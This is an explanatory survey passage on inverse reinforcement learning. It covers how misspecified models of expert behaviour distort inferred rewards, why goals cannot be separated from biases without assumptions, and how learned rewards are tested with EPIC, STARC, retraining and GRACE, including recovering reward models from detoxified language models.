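Everything so far assumes that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model. Researchers commonly use three models:

- An **optimal** expert takes only actions with the highest possible return.
- A **noisily rational** expert takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the return from taking the action and then acting optimally. A larger β means fewer mistakes.
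- A **maximum-entropy** expert maximises return plus α times entropy.

The last two sound alike but can favour different actions. Suppose one door leads to a single prize worth 2, and another leads to a choice of ten prizes worth 1 each. With α = β = 1 and no discounting, the noisily rational expert picks the single prize 73% of the time. The maximum-entropy expert also values having ten options, which adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the second door's value, so it picks that door 79% of the time. An observer who mistakes this expert for a noisily rational one will conclude that the prizes behind the second door are better.

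Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes of this kind are harmless given unlimited data. The stricter of their two standards requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The looser one requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
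|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | A wrong β | Any, if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum-entropy | A wrong α | A wrong α, and others with no simple description |

A wrong α does no harm, because doubling α doubles the first term of the ambiguity formula and, since V is arbitrary, the result is the same reward on a larger scale. Even when the optimality model is correct, it cannot recover the full ranking, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. The noisily rational model tolerates the most error, but only if the expert chooses the best action more often than any other, which a person with a consistent bias may not do.

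### A wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even by the looser standard. For example, suppose an expert can take a small prize now or wait ten steps for a large one. We know that the small prize is worth 1, and the expert waits 60% of the time. Under the maximum-entropy model with α = 1, the large prize must then be worth 1.41 after discounting.

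If the expert's discount factor is 0.9, the large prize is worth 4.03. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that the prize is worth 1.55. Both combinations of discount factor and prize value explain the recordings perfectly, but they lead to different predictions when the expert chooses between the large prize after one step and three small prizes immediately. Waiting is worth 3.63 to the expert, who waits 65% of the time. The observer values waiting at 1.54 and predicts that the expert will wait only 19% of the time.

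The error can be much larger if nothing restricts the reward. Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only when it uses the true γ. Suppose the observer assumes 0.98 and the true value is 0.99. A reward shaped with 0.98 then leaves an extra term of −0.01 × Φ(s′) on every move. If Φ is 1,000 at the goal, that is a penalty of 10 for arriving there. Under the observer's assumed γ, this shaped reward explains the recordings as well as any other, so they cannot rule it out.

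In their 2023 theorems, Skalse and Abate counted any difference in the optimal policies as a failure, but they expected small errors in γ to do less damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they therefore measured the distance between rewards. They removed the shaping, rescaled both rewards to the same size and took half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. They found that very mild errors in the model can still produce very large errors in the reward, a more pessimistic conclusion than they had expected.

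These theorems describe worst cases, and a sensible restriction on the reward can rule them out, as it did for the two prizes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour also led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Goals and irrationality

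It may seem that a better model is only a matter of more data, and that with enough recordings we could learn a person's goals and biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their argument has six steps:

1. Behaviour results from a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all of a person's biases. An observer sees only the actions.
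2. Every reward fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The planner could simply ignore the reward and do what the person does.
3. More observation cannot help, because all these pairs predict the same actions in every situation.
4. A preference for simple explanations does not help either, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be.
5. The true explanation is probably more complicated than those absurd pairs.
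6. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and an explanation of almost the same complexity.

Take a driver who always brakes late. All of these explanations fit:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Arriving quickly and safely | Plans sensibly but misjudges distances |
| Nothing matters | Does whatever this driver does, by reflex |
| 1 for each action this driver takes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
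| −1 for each action this driver takes | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Arriving late and crashing | Misjudges distances and pursues the opposite of its goals |

The third row resembles the reward with V = 0 in the two-room example, which rewarded pressing button 2 for its own sake. There, a second environment revealed the mistake because we assumed that the expert was rational in both. If the planner is also unknown, the reflex in the second row can explain the behaviour in both environments, so the ambiguity remains.

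Step 4 needs a definition of simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann used the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running a planner on a reward produces the behaviour, so no planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs in the middle three rows need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to this minimum.

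*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post that builds on the paper, puts the same point in terms of probability. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will change the odds between them. If we start out thinking that a driver is nine times as likely to want safety as to want a crash, we will still think so after watching a million hours of driving. This would hardly matter in physics, where either theory would do for making predictions, but a machine that tries to help the driver will act differently depending on which theory it accepts.

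Step 5 is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable explanation has to specify the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers sway people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. But those details affect behaviour, so a full description of the behaviour already has to account for them. If people's actions come from something like goals and a planner, the shortest description of their behaviour might contain both. The true explanation would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, though simplicity still would not single it out. Step 6 does not depend on the conjecture, because turning any explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs.

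The argument also depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could make any chosen explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

### What can be added to the behaviour

One reply is to put known biases into the model. Psychologists have found that people discount the future hyperbolically, meaning they are impatient about short delays and relatively patient about long ones. Evans and colleagues built this into inverse reinforcement learning and inferred a person's preferences and planning biases together. Others have modelled attitudes to risk. Including known biases narrows the possible planners, but someone must first decide which patterns are biases. A person who always takes the small prize now may be impatient against their own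 interests or may just want the small prize. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead, but faced serious practical difficulties.

Another reply is to ask people. Brown's ranked demonstrations rule out a reward of zero everywhere, and a driver who says "I braked too late" rules out late braking as the aim. Strictly, answers and rankings are also behaviour, and a planner that always lies would restore the ambiguity. But assuming that people usually mean what they say is much weaker than assuming that they usually act in their own interests. It isn't completely safe, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people gave different accounts of their values when the questions came in a different order, or changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

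Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some assumptions cannot come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they specify which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must already rely on such assumptions. Every method covered so far relies on some too. Ziebart's model, for example, assumes that a driver takes better routes more often than worse ones, which rules out the driver who pursues the opposite of every goal.

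Writing such assumptions down lets other people dispute them, which they may well do. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

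## Testing whether a learned reward captures what the expert intended

Behaving like the expert is only weak evidence that a learner's reward describes what the expert wanted. On Hopper, a learner given a constant reward still reached about a third of the expert's score. A discriminator that keeps changing can also lead a learner to the right behaviour even if none of the rewards it provides along the way would work on its own, as in the left/right example.

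Even a frozen reward can be wrong and still train an agent that imitates the expert well. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent correctly goes to A. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice, instead of B.

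Researchers can test a learned reward in four main ways, starting with the weakest: comparing it with a known true reward, training a new policy on it, changing the environment and training again, and asking the expert about new cases.

### Comparing it with the true reward

In a benchmark the true reward is known, so we can correlate it with the learned reward over a set of moves. But shaping and scale can distort this comparison. For example, suppose an environment has two rooms, A and B, and γ = 0.9. The first reward below gives 1 for ending a move in B. The second appears to favour being outside B.

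| Move | First reward | Second reward | First, shaping removed | Second, shaping removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| A to B | 1 | −7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | 10 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B, stay | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second reward is the first one doubled, plus shaping with a potential of −10 in room B. The two rewards therefore rank all policies the same way, even though their correlation is −0.57. Under the second reward, staying in B forever returns 30, while leaving for A and staying there returns 10.

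Gleave's distance measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), detects this in three steps:

1. **Remove shaping.** Let m(s) be the average reward for moves out of state s, and M the average over all moves. Replace each reward R(s, s′) with R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM. For the second reward, m is −3.5 in A and 6.5 in B, and M is 1.5, so moving from A to B becomes −7 + 5.85 + 3.5 − 1.35 = 1.
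2. **Remove scale.** Correlation ignores the size of the numbers, so it doesn't matter that the last column is twice the one before it.
3. **Compare.** The distance is √((1 − correlation) / 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The distance here is 0. A reward of 1 for changing rooms would be 0.71 from both.

EPIC's averages include moves that the environment may not allow. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is then evaluated on inputs unlike its training data, where its values are inaccurate. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the environment's real dynamics instead. One version replaces m(s) with the value of each state under a random policy. In the second reward, these values are 10 for A and 20 for B, so the reward for moving from A to B becomes −7 − 10 + 0.9 ×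 20 = 1, as before. STARC also averages the reward over an action's random outcomes. It then divides each reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results, which is 0 only if the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much true return an agent can lose, in the worst case, by following the wrong reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. EPIC gives only an upper bound, relative to the size of the reward's values, and that bound can be very loose. For nine states, four actions, γ = 0.99 and rewards of size 1, it allows a loss of up to 518 at a distance of 0.001, although no two returns can differ by more than 200.

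In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between the distance separating two rewards and the actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and up to 0.87 for STARC. Estimates are rougher in continuous environments. For a simulated arm, the estimated STARC distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0, though STARC still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order.

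These comparisons also depend on which moves they include. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, that matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared it with other rewards in the maze that Fu and colleagues used. The "mixed" column uses moves from both a random policy and an expert. The last three columns give returns under the true reward, so higher is better.

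| Reward | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, mixed moves | Learner trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
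| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

On random moves, Mirage looked like the best of the learned or altered rewards, but policies trained on it failed.

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in rewards that fall in larger clusters. This helps only if the methods make different mistakes, but many of them share the same model of the expert and so may make the same ones.

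### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

The two AIRL rows show that a learner can succeed even when its learned reward is a poor guide for training a new policy. Both original learners did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. But when Gleave and colleagues froze the learned rewards and trained new policies from scratch, those policies did far worse, even in the same maze. The researchers suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the original learner made by the end of training, but not for the different moves a new policy makes at the start.

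This conflicts with the 2017 result, in which AIRL's state-only reward still worked after the wall moved. Fu's use of older samples and a simple linear reward may explain the difference. Still, *EvIL* (2024) reports the same failure more generally. In its experiments, rewards recovered with modern deep imitation methods were ineffective for retraining a policy, even in the environment where the expert was recorded.

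Rewards learned from people's comparisons can fail this way too. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that how badly they fail depends on the design of the reward model and the mix of runs it was trained on. The paper calls for more evaluations that involve retraining a policy.

The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct faulty rewards, then trains new policies on the corrected ones. The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in the glucose task deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as in the repair, but a reward that works only up to a certain amount of training still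 favours the wrong behaviour in the end. The frozen discriminator in Chi's language-model experiment failed in a similar way.

A policy trained on the learned reward may perform badly even if the reward is right, because the reinforcement learning algorithm may have failed to optimise it. A good score doesn't prove that the reward is right either, since a constant positive reward would also produce one on tasks that mostly require staying upright. Training another policy on that constant reward would show how much of the score comes from simply rewarding the policy for staying upright.

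### Changing the environment and asking the expert

In one of Gleave's examples, an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. One reward favours a particular path and the other penalises falling. The best route is the same under both rewards if every move goes as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, the second reward favours a route further from the edge. Retraining on a slippery grid would reveal the difference, as moving the wall and disabling the legs did for AIRL.

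A learned reward that produces a good policy in one altered environment can still fail in another, and retraining tests only the changes that someone thought to make. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted rewards directly to the true reward's values on an expert's moves. In one grid world, the learned reward closely matched the true one on those moves but followed a different rule. Adding a second goal block distorted the learned reward's values, but they still led to a good policy. In another altered version, the learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of 0.

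Asking the expert questions can cover situations that are hard to set up. The most useful questions are those to which plausible rewards imply different answers, such as "If A were closed, would you choose B or C?" Questions can also reveal preferences that never affect the expert's decisions, such as a farmer's love of sunny days.

Asking about every learned reward would take too many queries, so Gleave and colleagues suggest using a limited number to build a stand-in for the true reward. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. The 0.05 bound is difficult to establish because no list of questions covers every case.

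### A relevant feature but a poor reward

Researchers can also examine a reward directly by changing one input at a time. *KlaskTron-IL* did this with the GAIL discriminator from its tabletop game, varying only the distance between the peg and the ball in recorded expert moves. The discriminator's raw output fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1.0.

The expert's training reward had included closeness to the ball, which was a relevant feature. Yet the GAIL learner played passively and drifted towards the centre. It outscored a cloned policy by about 1.36 goals to 1, but lost more episodes by putting its own peg in the goal.

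A rank correlation measures only the order of the scores. The raw output ranged from 0.00 to 0.09, so D varied only between 0.50 and 0.52. Under GAIL's formula, the reward would be 0.69 per step far from the ball and 0.74 close to it. A difference that small could still guide a learner if nothing else affected the reward, but other features or noise easily outweigh it.

The paper does not attribute the poor play to the narrow range. The expert never commanded more than 0.2 metres per second, while the learner commanded its maximum of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator may have relied on speed. But if it had relied heavily on speed, it should have classified far more than 55–60% of pairs correctly. One possible reason it didn't is that training paused the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's pairs passed 75%. Either way, the reward did not correct the obvious difference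 in speed between the learner and the expert.

The researchers suggest using such probes to find features for a hand-written reward. That could save work, but the designer would still have to choose the weights. Being near the ball helps with scoring, but a large reward for it could teach the peg to follow the ball without ever shooting.

### Rewards written as readable code

PARED made its reward readable by restricting it to a few features. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, instead have a language model write the reward as a Python program. Sapora and colleagues presented the method at ICLR in 2026. It works in three stages:

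1. The model reads expert demonstrations and writes a first set of reward programs.
2. An evolutionary search improves them. It scores each program with AIRL's discriminator objective, shows the model some states the program scored badly, and asks for a corrected version. The best programs survive to the next round.
3. A policy trains on the best program. Its runs join the negative examples, and the search can start again.

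The main tests used 20 tasks from BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. GRACE had eight demonstrations per task and GAIL had 2,000. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on each reward for some of these tasks.

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors in order | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the door in a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
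| Put each ball in the correct room | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks with one reward | 95% | 31% | 92% |

The comparison favours GRACE, because its programs received the type and colour of every object as numbers, while GAIL's discriminator worked from images. The second row also shows a weakness of retraining as a test. The true reward is given only for success, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress, so the true reward looks worse even though it defines the task.

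On held-out data from every BabyAI task, GRACE's reward programs scored all the expert's successful states above all the negative states, which came from an untrained agent's runs. Separating these two groups is much easier than guiding a new policy. On the matching-door task, the policy trained on GRACE's reward succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward.

GRACE also did well on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, but on Humanoid, agents trained on its reward scored 5,809–5,921, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers. They also trained agents on GRACE's rewards for three tasks in an Android phone's clock app.

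Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE often wrote a reward program for the two-door task that ignored the order of the doors. For the ball-sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. An untrained agent rarely opens both doors in the wrong order, so the negative examples probably didn't include a case that exposed the first error. Adding one relevant failure was enough to fix such errors.

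A reader can find other problems in the published programs. The timer program gives the full reward for entering the right digits, even if the timer isn't running. Whether that is an error depends on what the user wanted, but the choice is at least visible in the code. Another rule takes the minutes and seconds from the display and sets the hours to zero, so the program would treat "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds" as five minutes.

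The Hopper program is harder to interpret because it refers to the robot's measurements only by number. One comment describes a bonus when measurement 0 is negative, but the code gives a penalty. The penalty is 2.5 for a value of −1 and 2 for a value of 1, so the program slightly favours the positive sign, which its comments describe as typical of the learner. GRACE's Hopper policies still scored 95–97% as much as those trained on the true reward. A reader who trusted the comments would therefore misunderstand the reward, and checking the policy's score would probably not reveal the mistake.

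### Recovering the reward of a trained language model

Developers often train language models on a reward learned from human feedback, then release the models without the reward. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover such a reward from a model's responses. They trained two small models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier provided the reward, so they knew the reward they were trying to recover.

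Their method treats the detoxified model as the expert and the original model as a worse alternative. It learns a weighted sum of the original model's internal features that scores the expert's text higher, with a double penalty when the original model's text scores higher instead. On 500 sentences that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, the learned rewards matched the labels 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

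These figures measure agreement with people, not with the reward that trained the model. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original, so they cannot be exact copies of it. The training sentences were also already sorted into toxic and harmless ones, which makes it hard to tell how much the method learned from the model's behaviour.

Joselowitz and colleagues then retrained the models with the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text was 12.4% before any detoxification, 6.7% with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence that the recovered reward captures the original's intent, because the original reward had barely reduced toxicity. When the original detoxification had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered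 reward was right only about half the time, and training on it increased toxicity to 16.5%.

Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the rewards saved after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of them classified text about equally well but gave it different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength that reflects different human preferences. But all eight rewards came from the same training run on the same data, so the differences more likely reflect when each was saved. Some of the differences may also not matter, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which response is best. A distance such as STARC would measure how much real disagreement remains.

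Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, did measure that distance. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, which it can identify from toxicity labels or the reward's own scores. They used 20,000 pairs of responses from a model before and after detoxification. Each response counts as a single step, so STARC only has to remove the average score and the scale. Higher is better for the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification accuracy, and lower is better for the STARC distance.

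| Method | F1 | STARC distance to the original reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures found from its own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version in the last row was the best classifier but the furthest of the three from the original reward. The paper's text reports that this version had the lowest distance, which contradicts the paper's results.

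Patel and colleagues also prove that requiring a larger score difference on failures leaves fewer possible rewards, and conclude that this reduces ambiguity. But because their rewards are linear, the stricter requirement rules out only rewards whose scale is too small. If a reward scores a difficult pair 0.5 apart and the new rule requires 1, doubling the reward satisfies the rule without changing how it ranks responses. The proof therefore doesn't explain the improvement in the second row.

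On 10,000 test comments, the standard reward was right on 77.0% and the failure-aware version from the last row was right on 82.5%. The two rewards were recovered from the same model but disagreed on 1,458 comments, or about one in seven. When Patel and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on recovered rewards, about 9% of its responses were toxic with the standard reward and 6% with a failure-aware one, compared with 4% for the original reward.
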